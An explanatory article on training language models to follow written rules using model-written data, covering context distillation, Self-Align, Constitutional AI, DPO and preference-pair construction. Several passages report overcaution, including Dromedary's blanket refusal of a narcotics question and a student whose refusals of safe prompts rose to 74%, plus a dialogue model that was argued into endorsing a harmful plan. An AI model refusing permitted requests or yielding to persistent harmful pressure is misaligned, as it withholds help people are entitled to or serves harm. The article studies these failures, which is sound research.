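# Self-Alignment of Language Models with Synthetic Data from a Larger Model

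## What self-alignment means and what it needs

Self-alignment trains a language model to follow stated rules of behaviour, using data that language models have written. People supply the rules, sometimes no more than a page of them, and a model writes the example conversations that paid workers would otherwise have to produce. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The teacher may be a copy of the student or a larger model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, currently uses the method and reports that training on model-written documents about Claude's rules improved Claude's alignment, and that the improvement survived later training.

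### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers take a very large body of web pages, books and code and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until it gives high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Ji, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians*, write the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, as

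$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Nothing in this formula concerns helpfulness or harm. The pretrained model can nevertheless continue a transcript in which a user puts a question to an assistant, and that already makes it a crude assistant. The rest of the training, known as post-training, adjusts how the assistant in the transcript responds. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes this stage as refining a character that the model could already play: training promotes knowledgeable and helpful replies and suppresses useless or harmful ones.

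That correction has usually come from people, who write example answers or pick the better of two. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, counted 77,000 annotations behind InstructGPT, a sibling of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Safety data is hard to label because the right reply to a dangerous request depends on details that are hard to convey to annotators, and the guidelines keep changing as models and their users change. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe annotators at OpenAI who ranked replies to messages about self-harm and favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. When instructions are vague, annotators fall back on their own judgement, and the trained model may then sound judgemental or become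 prone to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Fixing these faults often requires relabelling the data.

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human preference label costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, and a synthetic label for helpfulness about one cent. Almost all of that cent paid for a second model to judge each pair of replies 32 times; writing the more than 100,000 conversations cost under $16 in total. The student models made most of their gains from synthetic data with the first few hundred dollars' worth. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it passed the best synthetic result in two of three student models, and it never caught up on summarisation. They ran no safety tests, so their results don't show whether training on the cheaper data produces a safe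 model.

### What the training rewards

Once the data exist, most of the work rests on two losses and one measure of distance. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to reproduce given replies. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to the reply and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. This rewards the student for making the given reply likely, word by word, whatever the reply contains. A needless apology in the data is as much a target as the sound advice after it.

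The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, $Q$, lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere. Suppose a teacher refuses some request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, while the student does each half the time. The divergence of student from teacher is then about 0.37, but with the roles exchanged it is about 0.51, so the order matters. Training that minimises the divergence, with the teacher as $P$, rewards the student for matching all of the teacher's probabilities, whereas SFT on a single reply shows the student only one sample from that distribution. Developers also use the divergence as a penalty that grows as a model drifts away from its starting point.

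That second use leads to direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older procedure a separate reward model learns to score replies, and the student then seeks high scores $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible student under that objective has a known form: its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the score gives $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The standard model of preferences looks only at the difference between two replies' scores, so the prompt term cancels, and the student's own probabilities can stand in for the reward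 model. What remains is a loss on preference pairs, each with a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. Let $\rho(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which is positive when the student finds a reply likelier than the reference copy does. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\right]$$

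Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the student raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference copy. The student and the reference start out identical, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Banerjee and colleagues used, it falls to about 0.31 once the two log-ratios differ by 10. Pairs that the student still ranks the wrong way round have the largest effect on its parameters.

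DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected replies. The chosen reply can therefore become less likely during training, so long as the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. Ji and colleagues list this among DPO's known weaknesses. The student can also widen the gap by learning any feature that separates chosen from rejected replies. If the chosen replies all come from one model and the rejected ones from another, the student can do well by picking up the first model's style.

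### Three arrangements under one name

In the narrowest sense of self-alignment, a model learns from its own output. Anthropic trained Claude's character this way in 2024. The company said its pipeline "uses only synthetic data generated by Claude itself" (quoted in Willison, 2024), although researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. A developer with a family of models can instead use a large model to generate training data for a smaller one, for example a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family for an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. A developer with no strong model can train on replies from another company's model. Alpaca, an early open assistant, learned from 52,000 outputs of OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, and Vicuna learned from users' conversations with ChatGPT.

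Researchers use the term "self-alignment" loosely. Ji and colleagues define it as alignment in which the model supplies its own training signal, yet they include a method in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 writes the questions. Sun and colleagues, whose method is called Self-Align, are stricter. They argue that students such as Alpaca and Vicuna "indirectly inherit" their teachers' dependence on human supervision, because another company had already paid for the labels. They reserve the phrase "self-alignment from scratch" for a method that starts from a merely pretrained model, uses no aligned teacher, and in their case needed fewer than 300 lines of human writing.

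This seems right, but it applies to more than the models trained on ChatGPT's output. A small model also inherits human supervision when its training data comes from a larger model in the same family that was trained on human feedback. So does a model that learns from its own replies after such training. Claude is an example, since Sun and colleagues list it as a product of human feedback. How much human supervision went into the teacher is therefore a separate question from whether teacher and student are the same model. "Self-alignment" can be used broadly, for any training towards stated rules on model-written data, as long as the teacher is named each time.

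The choice of teacher can decide how safe the student becomes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared all three arrangements in one experiment with six students of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They built preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and varied where the chosen reply came from: the student itself, a larger model, or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their yardstick was the attack success rate, the share of harmful or adversarial requests that draw a harmful reply. In their version GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the rate is the percentage of 100 replies that score a 5, so that a reply scoring 4 counts as a successful defence. Students that learned from their own replies had the lowest rates, and those that took a stronger model's replies as the chosen ones had the highest. (Even here "own" has a limit: a separate reward model picked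 the student's best and worst replies.)

### Why a model might be able to teach itself

A model can improve by studying its own answers because its default behaviour is only a sample of what it can do. It may label a reply it would have written itself as harmful, and it may behave well under instructions that are absent from ordinary use. The data it produces can therefore be better than its default behaviour.

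The work of Mu and colleagues illustrates the first of these. They needed a model to grade replies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology or complies with a request. They chose one trained only to be helpful, without safety training, and it was more precise at spotting forbidden content. On replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, the smallest grader was right 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, while the largest was right 94% of the time. Narrow questions also worked better than asking for one overall verdict under a long policy.

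Evidence for the second comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant before the input to pretrained models. Although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing anything dangerous, the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Their text also became less toxic, most of all in the largest models when the input was toxic. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gives the general principle that if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to hold that the model already has it. It is then easier to train the model to show that behaviour by default.

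The argument is limited because a model's own data will not show a capacity that no prompt brings out. Larger models are better at recognizing harm and responding to instructions, so a small model is poorly suited to generating its own training data. This is the natural reason to use data from a larger model instead. The results of Wang and colleagues conflict with this reasoning.

### Context distillation, the simplest case

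Context distillation turns a prompted behaviour into a default one. The teacher writes replies with instructions in its prompt, and the student trains on the replies with the instructions taken out. For a single question:

- The teacher receives "Do not help anyone enter property that is not theirs; suggest a lawful course. How do I get into my neighbour's shed?" and writes a reply.
- The student receives "How do I get into my neighbour's shed?" and trains towards the same reply.

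Askell and colleagues introduced the technique to avoid carrying their 14 conversations, some 4,600 words, in front of every request. Their loss was

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the fixed context and $X$ text from a large general corpus. The student, $p_\theta$, never sees $C$ and has to predict as though it did. Simply training on the context would teach something else. Given the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt, a model expects 64 next; a model trained on that list merely comes to expect lists of numbers, and does not open with 64.

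Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, made this a general procedure. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the teacher and student start with the same parameters and differ only in their inputs. On ten language tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, the student without instructions scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after, compared with 43.4 for the teacher with instructions. Leaving out the instructions made the student's inputs about eleven times shorter. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a later paper on speeding up the process, names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for this kind of distillation.

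Distillation recovers most of the benefit of a prompt, though perhaps not all. When people compared the prompted and distilled versions of Askell and colleagues' assistant, they preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time. But Sun and colleagues found that their trained model beat its prompted original on alignment benchmarks, so the prompted teacher doesn't strictly limit how well the trained model can do.

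Alignment may also make a model less capable. Askell and colleagues called this an alignment tax; the narrower term safety tax means the loss of reasoning or other ability caused by safety training. In their tests, the prompt made small models worse at writing code and the two largest somewhat better, while both prompting and distillation slightly lowered scores on a word-prediction test at every model size. Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might reduce ability more than these mild ones.

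### The order of the work

A full project adds several steps around this core. For the hotline problem, someone first writes the rules, often as a constitution, which is a statement of how the model should behave. One rule might be to offer a crisis line that serves the user's country. The next step is to prepare prompts, which would include messages from distressed people in many places. They would also include harmless questions on the same topic, such as a student asking about suicide statistics, so that the student model does not learn to refuse the whole topic. A model that is given the rules then writes the replies, and may criticise and rewrite them or rank several. One model can fill most of these roles. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's statement about the constitution that guides its models, Claude uses that constitution to produce relevant conversations, replies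 in line with its values and rankings of possible replies.

The developer must also choose whether the student, a larger related model or an outside model writes the training data. The developer then checks the finished data for problems such as wrong phone numbers or a thousand near-copies of one reply, often with the help of a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The student trains on the remaining data by SFT, DPO or both, without the rules in its prompt. Finally, the developer tests the student on requests that were not in the training data. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the developer must also measure over-refusal and the safety tax.

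## Turning written rules into training dialogues

Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of requests and replies, so a developer who starts with a page of rules has to produce both. Self-Align, a 2023 method from Sun and colleagues, produces them in four stages. It uses LLaMA-65B to generate the training data, then trains the same model on that data. LLaMA-65B is a text predictor from Meta with 65 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Sun and colleagues called the finished assistant Dromedary. Dromedary is weak by today's standards, but developers still follow the outline of Self-Align, and much of the later work has gone into choosing better requests.

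### The Self-Align recipe

In the first stage, LLaMA-65B writes the requests. The stage starts with Self-Instruct, an earlier method in which people write 175 tasks by hand and a language model adds new ones. A filter removes poor or repetitive tasks, the rest join the pool, and the model writes more from the enlarged pool. This produced 267,597 requests. Sun and colleagues also wanted questions that a model tends to get wrong, so they wrote 20 topic prompts, each with a type of question, a topic and a sample. In one prompt, the type is questions that require real-time information and the topic is the weather in New York. The model proposed new topics for each type and wrote questions about them, adding 99,121 requests.

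Most of these 20 topic prompts concern the limits of the model's knowledge, such as who will win a future election, although the paper describes them as red-teaming, which normally means attacking a model to provoke harmful behaviour. The prompt closest to harm is about what to do on seeing someone steal from a store, so dangerous requests mostly had to turn up by chance.

Two of the paper's demonstrations illustrate the remaining stages. In one, the request is for the most lethal narcotic, and in the other, it is for the steps in cooking scrambled eggs.

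In the second stage, the model writes replies. Before each request, it receives 16 rules and five worked examples, about 1,800 tokens in all. In the examples, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" before answering, with a sentence on what the question is about and the numbers of the rules that apply. None of the examples contains a harmful request, so the model has only the wording of rule 1, on ethics, to guide its reply to one.

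When asked about narcotics, the model noted that they are illegal, cited rule 1, and declined to give any information about them. When asked for an egg recipe, it cited rule 13, which calls for step-by-step explanations, and wrote the recipe as a numbered list.

The refusal is a poor one, because a parent or a nursing student could have a good reason to ask which drug is deadliest. Rule 1 covers "illegal, immoral, or harmful topics", and the model seems to have applied it to the whole topic, regardless of how the user might use the answer.

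The third stage is called "principle engraving". After filtering, 258,878 pairs of request and reply remained. Sun and colleagues deleted the rules, the worked examples and the internal thoughts, and trained the original LLaMA-65B on what was left. This is context distillation, except that the reasoning is deleted too. The narcotics question is now followed directly by its refusal, and the egg question by its recipe. The student has to learn from many such pairs which requests to refuse.

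The engraved model had two faults. It sometimes recited a passage from Wikipedia instead of answering, and its replies were too short. The short replies may be partly due to the method, because the rules and examples nearly filled the model's input window and Sun and colleagues had to cap each reply at 256 tokens. To fix these faults, they added a fourth stage, "verbose cloning". They wrote a new prompt describing an assistant that gives long, detailed answers and responds to harmful requests by stressing the consequences. They had the engraved model answer the requests again under this prompt, then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA-65B on the resulting 358,777 replies. The final Dromedary therefore learned from a model trained on the replies written under the 16 rules, but did not train on those replies itself.

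Lengthening the responses probably added detail to the egg recipe and turned the narcotics refusal into a lecture. When a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the final Dromedary model declines and then lists seven points against stealing, including that it can lead to guilt and shame.

### What Dromedary gained and lost

Sun and colleagues tested the model on the HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) evaluation, which compares two replies to a question. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the better reply a higher probability.

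| | LLaMA-65B | Dromedary before lengthening | Final Dromedary | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Helpful | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Honest | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Overall | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The model's harmlessness score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, close to ChatGPT's, without anyone labelling replies. But each category has only about 50 comparisons, so the increase is only about ten more correct answers. Recognising the safer of two replies is also easier than writing a safe one, and the paper doesn't report an attack success rate.

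Lengthening the answers lowered the overall score by two points, mostly in the "other" category. Sun and colleagues call this a "verbose tax" and leave its cause open. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers fell from 0.74 to 0.72, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 0.57 to 0.61. A later version of Dromedary, built on a model with a larger input window and better-written worked examples, did well without the extra stage. This suggests that the second stage had caused the short answers and was the right place to fix them.

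Dromedary's reported failures are more instructive than its scores. In one of the five worked examples, the user asks who Zhiqing Sun (the paper's first author) is, and the assistant says it lacks the information and asks for context. When the final Dromedary was asked the same question, it invented a professor born in 1966. When asked about today's weather in New York, it recited the city's population, although a worked example and a topic prompt were about the weather. Under rule 8, the assistant should recite what it knows about anything found in Wikipedia, and this rule may have overridden the ones about admitting ignorance.

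Sun and colleagues acknowledge that competing rules can produce unexpected behaviour, that the model's knowledge has gaps, and that no single set of rules suits every community. They also left removing rules one at a time for later work, so the results don't show which of the 16 rules made a difference.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current version of the method. A model receives the company's safety policy and a request, then writes several candidate replies along with its reasoning. A second model discards replies that assist with harm or refuse harmless requests. A third model then rewrites the reasoning to read as general thinking about safety rather than recite the policy. Like Dromedary, the student trains without the policy in its prompt, but it trains on the reasoning as well as the reply. It can therefore learn how to get from a request to a decision,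 which Dromedary had to infer from the decisions alone.

### Covering the kinds of harm

A rule affects the student only through requests that call for it. Sun and colleagues counted which rules their model named for two groups of requests. It mostly named the rules about reasoning, step-by-step explanation and creativity for the Self-Instruct requests, and named those about reciting knowledge and giving balanced views more often for the topic prompts. The ethical rule doesn't stand out in either group, so a developer who cares most about safety would have to deliberately add harmful requests.

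One way to find and fill gaps in a set of prompts is to cross two lists. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test set of 805 prompts, crosses a list of harm domains, such as cyber attacks and weapons, with a list of the forms of help a user might want. A model then writes new topics for combinations that are rare in the source material. The same grid could also be used to check training data, for instance to find that a dataset's only prompts about weapons are requests for instructions, with none for help with planning.

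Another way is to expand an existing collection of harmful prompts. Well-aligned models often refuse to translate or rephrase such prompts, so Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, first have a model replace the dangerous words with a labelled blank. A question about buying a particular drug, for example, becomes a question about buying an "illicit substance". The model translates this harmless template, then fills the blank in the new language with other drugs. It may also use something known locally, or an innocent item such as yeast. A different model checks the template and the finished prompts.

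Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful English prompts into 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages. Each original prompt is worded three ways in each language, and each wording is a template with up to five harmful fillings. Their tests suggest that this near-repetition is useful. Many templates drew an unsafe answer with only some fillings, and trying just one filling missed about half of the templates that could draw one. Language also made a difference for Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model, which gave no unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests in English but gave them to 13.7% of the translated versions.

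The 1.8 million prompts come from only 2,500 seeds, or about 720 prompts per seed, so a kind of harm missing from the seeds is probably missing from the prompts as well.

Coverage can also shrink after the prompts are written. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, asked a model to write refusals for some 40,000 harmful political prompts. After one attempt per prompt, nearly 20% had no refusal that a guard model accepted. A pipeline that drops these prompts may lose the requests that are hardest for the student model to refuse. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left 0.2% without an accepted refusal.

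### Harmless requests that look harmful

The narcotics refusal illustrates what happens when training data teach a model to refuse a whole topic instead of only the unsafe requests within it. López-Ávila and colleagues measured this effect in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained only on refusals of political manipulation. Its rate of unsafe replies on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming words or subjects, rose from 2% to 74%.

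Their remedy is to write prompts in pairs on the same subject, one that the assistant should refuse and one that it should answer. For example, one prompt might ask for a message to frighten a particular group of voters, and the other for an explanation of how the same election works. Because the subject is the same, the student has to tell the prompts apart by their purpose. Adding such pairs cut refusals of the harmless prompts in a separate test from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, though most developers would probably accept that tradeoff.

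López-Ávila and colleagues also built a larger set of 11,955 harmless prompts that look dangerous, across 18 types. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) uses a simpler procedure for the same purpose. A model keeps writing innocent requests with sensitive keywords until it has five valid and different ones for each topic. The final training mix also contains harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones.

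Models have difficulty writing prompts close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. *OpenSafeIntent* reports that its generator, GPT-5.4, often made prompts with both good and bad uses "too malicious or too benign". The templates of Neuwinger and colleagues have a related problem. Safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often disagreed with a harmless label because the softened prompt still read as harmful. Training a student to answer every prompt labelled harmless in full would therefore be a mistake. The dataset partly allows for this by marking some prompts where a useful answer should still leave out certain details.

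Training on harmless twins also doesn't always keep a student from refusing harmless requests too often. After supervised fine-tuning on a mix of refusals and harmless answers, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo refused 28.4% of harmless twins in one test, up from 2.7%. The rate for another student, Apertus-8B, rose only from 10.3% to 13.4%. The disputed labels inflate these figures somewhat, but they can't explain the difference between the two models, because both were tested on the same prompts.

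### Conversations with several turns

All the prompts so far are single messages, but a user can argue with a refusal. *UNIWIZ* (Das and Srihari, 2024) gives the example of COSMO, an open dialogue model that at first argued against a user's harmful plan. Its arguments grew weaker as the conversation continued, and it eventually endorsed the plan.

Das and Srihari responded with UniWiz, a dataset in which the user keeps arguing. For each conversation, they took a questionable remark from an existing collection and a bad intention from a database of everyday events. Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, then wrote both sides, with the user defending the remark and the assistant countering each new argument. After removing the cases in which Claude refused to write, they had about 4,350 conversations. Claude then continued each one in several ways, using facts about people or things mentioned in it,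 to train the student model in accuracy too. After quality checks, 17,638 conversations remained, with an average of 17.3 turns, compared with 5.7 in ProsocialDialog, an earlier safety dataset.

The number of conversations overstates the variety, because about four share each opening argument. Training probably also cut off the ends of many conversations, because a typical one is more than 1,000 words long and Das and Srihari set the student's maximum input at 1,024 tokens.

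On 300 safety prompts, Claude 2.1 preferred the student trained on UniWiz to one trained on two older datasets 57% of the time. This lead is modest, and Claude 2.1 had also written the UniWiz data. In a separate test, Claude rated Mistral's own assistant, which was trained on an undisclosed amount of data, higher than the final UniWiz model, even though the UniWiz model had also had preference training.

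The assistant in UniWiz is designed to argue well from the first turn, so the student never sees it recover from a mistake. Some conversations in Reflection AI contain harmful material in earlier turns, and the student trains only on the last turn, where the assistant stops and refuses to go further. This seems useful, since an attacker who has obtained one bad answer will usually ask for another.

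### Requests that sound like real users

Self-Align asked its model for requests that were "short and concise, as a single sentence". Real users often ramble, leave things out and explain why they want to know. A student model trained on harmful requests only in this short form may fail to recognise one in a long message, or may treat any long message about a sensitive subject as an attack.

López-Ávila and colleagues therefore build each prompt in steps, from a topic to a subtopic, then to a particular aim, and finally to a request in the voice of an invented person with that aim. They also vary the style and draw a target length from four ranges, because models otherwise write mostly short prompts. Anthropic also builds prompts in layers in its work on ethical advice. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* instead selects existing prompts of moderate length, on the grounds that very short ones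 are too simple and very long ones are often poor.

Experts rated the multilingual templates 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but each language had only one or two experts, and a fluent sentence may still be one that no user would send. Comparing the templates with real conversations would be a better test. Developers can also search for prompts that make the current student fail and add them to the next round, as Reflection AI does.

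### What people still decide

In Self-Align, people wrote fewer than 300 lines and the model turned them into more than 250,000 training pairs, so each line had a large influence on the training data. The researchers brainstormed the 16 rules, drawing on Anthropic's earlier rules and those of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and said that a wider group of people should rewrite them.

*Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2024) objects that good rules take labour and expertise to write, and that only large models can follow them. Its method, ISARA, uses no written rules. It starts from 64 questions with good answers for each category of harm. The model reads eight of these pairs and writes a new question. It then looks up the most similar earlier questions and imitates their answers to write its own. After a filter removes duplicates and very short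 texts, the model trains on the new pairs and repeats the process.

For LLaMA-7B, the share of harmful answers to questions about discrimination fell from 37.6% to 1.2%, compared with 9.2% after training on the 64 pairs alone. Over three categories, the share fell from 31.9% to 9.2% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, but only from 29.5% to 22.1% for one with 350 million.

ISARA mostly shifts human judgement from writing rules to choosing examples. Someone must still choose the categories and the 64 answers to imitate, and the reasons for those choices are harder to inspect than a written rule. The evaluation also depends on human judgement, because the classifier that counted harmful answers was trained on the same labelled dataset that supplied the 64 examples.

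People also choose where a topic becomes off limits. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different boundaries within politics even if they share a base model. In the multilingual dataset, all descendants of an English seed inherit its harm label. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that the name of a local extremist group can make a request more serious than its inherited label suggests. They have not yet relabelled a sample to measure how often this happens.

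## Improving the replies by critique, comparison and simulation

Self-Align keeps the model's first reply unless a filter removes it, so the blanket refusal to discuss narcotics went into the training data unchanged. A model can often do better on a second attempt, or when it has another reply to compare with the first. Developers have found several ways to use this, which differ in what the teacher model has to do.

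### Draft, critique and revision

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model edits its own replies. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with models of up to 52 billion parameters that had been trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm. Such models answer many harmful requests, so their drafts contain plenty to correct.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app with the invented name VeryEasyHack. The model then receives a prewritten instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. In its critique, it writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to remove the harmful content, the model rewrites its reply, calling the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advising against it and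 warning of legal trouble. The student trains on only the user's question and the rewrite, without the draft, the critique or either instruction, just as context distillation leaves the rules out of the training data.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, each a pair of instructions, one for critique and one for revision, with its own emphasis. They drew one principle at random for each round of critique and revision, and ran four rounds on 182,831 harmful requests. People had written 42,496 of these requests, and a model had written the rest. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so they added worked examples to the prompt. They then took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful replies to keep it useful.

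The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Later rounds kept raising the harmlessness score, which came from a preference model trained on human comparisons. But Bai and colleagues found the gains less obvious when they read the replies, and they warn that such scores are less reliable when they are high. Helpfulness scores fell as the rounds went on, so one or two rounds may be enough for many purposes. Using more principles did not clearly change the harmlessness score, though Bai and colleagues expected it to make the replies more varied.

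Bai and colleagues also tried asking for the rewrite directly, without a critique. Small models wrote safer revisions with a critique, but for large models it made no noticeable difference. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its rewrites generally improved on the drafts. This suggests that the instruction to rewrite accounted for most of the improvement in large models. They kept the critiques because these give people some view of the model's reasoning, but that argument is weaker if the critiques are often wrong.

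The method fails when the teacher can't repair its own draft. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, used the open model Mixtral as the teacher and found that about 18% of its revised replies to harmful requests were still unsafe. Gallego also made use of the draft, which Constitutional AI discards at this stage. The revision $r$ becomes the chosen reply of a preference pair and the draft $o$ the rejected one, and an outside model gives them scores $s_r$ and $s_o$. The loss for the pair is

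$$-\left[\tau \log \hat{p}(r \succ o) + (1-\tau) \log \hat{p}(o \succ r)\right], \qquad \tau = \frac{s_r}{s_r + s_o}$$

where $\hat{p}(r \succ o)$ is the probability, as DPO calculates it, that the student prefers the revision. If the revision scores 4 and the draft 1, $\tau$ is 0.8, and the pair stops changing the student once that probability reaches 0.8. A bad revision gets a low score, which weakens or reverses its effect.

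Before training, OpenHermes, a student with 7 billion parameters, gave safe replies to 4% of harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on the revisions raised this to 46%, ordinary DPO to 94%, and DPO with the scores to 98%. A second student, Zephyr, started at 3% and reached 40%, 86% and 96% with the same three methods. Both students evidently learned much more when the training included the rejected drafts as well as the revisions. The small gain from the scores is less certain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo judged both the training pairs and the test replies.

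### AI preferences as the reward

In Constitutional AI, the revisions only prepare the student for reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned student writes two replies to each harmful request. A feedback model then receives the conversation, the two replies marked A and B, and a principle, such as choosing the reply that a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. The label is the probability that the feedback model gives to each letter, so a 70% preference for A is recorded as 70%. Bai and colleagues found that this worked much better than recording only a win for A.

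A preference model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and its scores become the reward. Constitutional AI therefore uses no human labels for harm, but it still relies on people to judge helpfulness.

Letting the feedback model reason before choosing made it more accurate at recognising the better reply, but also overconfident. Its reasoning usually ended in a firm choice, with a probability near 0 or 1, and students trained on such labels wrote more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues solved this by forcing every probability to between 40% and 60%.

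Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It almost never gave an evasive reply. The comparison somewhat favours the final model, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained their objections over evasive ones, whereas the other model's labels came from a time when crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. With too much training, the final model became harsh towards users, or ended most of its replies to harmful prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

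### Ranking replies by their source

AI feedback requires a model that can tell a good reply from a bad one, but two replies to the same prompt may hardly differ. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. LLaMA-7B wrote two replies that both helped the user do it, then gave one a 58% chance of being better. A student would train on that label even though it contains almost no information.

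The alternative is to produce the two replies in ways that make one likely to be better, and to skip the judging. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, did this in a method called ALMoST. They assumed that larger models answer better than smaller ones, and that more and better example conversations in the prompt also help. Five versions of LLaMA answered each of 10,000 questions, in this order of presumed quality:

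1. 30 billion parameters, with three examples of long, faithful answers
2. 30 billion parameters, with five of the polite conversations that Askell and colleagues had invented
3. 13 billion parameters, with three of those conversations
4. 7 billion parameters, with three
5. 7 billion parameters, with one

Kim and colleagues admit that the assumption is "often wrong", since any single reply depends partly on chance, and that the errors made training unstable. They therefore removed pairs whose chosen reply was suspiciously short, along with replies containing phrases such as "I don't know", although that is sometimes the honest answer. They also kept only the pairs that a second reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange websites, ranked in the same order. Each question's five replies can form ten pairs, so the questions could have supplied 100,000 pairs, but the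 final set had only 13,000.

A reward model was trained on these pairs and then used to pick the best of four replies at each turn of some 20,000 new conversations. LLaMA-7B was trained on those conversations and then by reinforcement learning. The resulting model chose the better reply in 68.8% of the comparisons in the helpful, honest and harmless evaluation, ahead of Alpaca's 62.9% but behind the 74.7% of Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT output. It scored only 60.3% on harmlessness. The reward model scored 76.0% overall, so the trained LLaMA-7B did not learn everything the reward model had learned about which replies are better.

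Yang and colleagues' method, RLCD, uses one model and changes only the prompt. Just before the assistant's turn, they insert a short bracketed description of the reply they want, harmless in one copy of the prompt and harmful in the other. The reply to the harmless version automatically counts as chosen. For the insulting claim, the harmless version produced a warning about the possible consequences, while the harmful version produced encouragement. They advise keeping the two prompts almost identical, so that the replies differ in harmfulness and little else, and consider this more important than maximizing the contrast.

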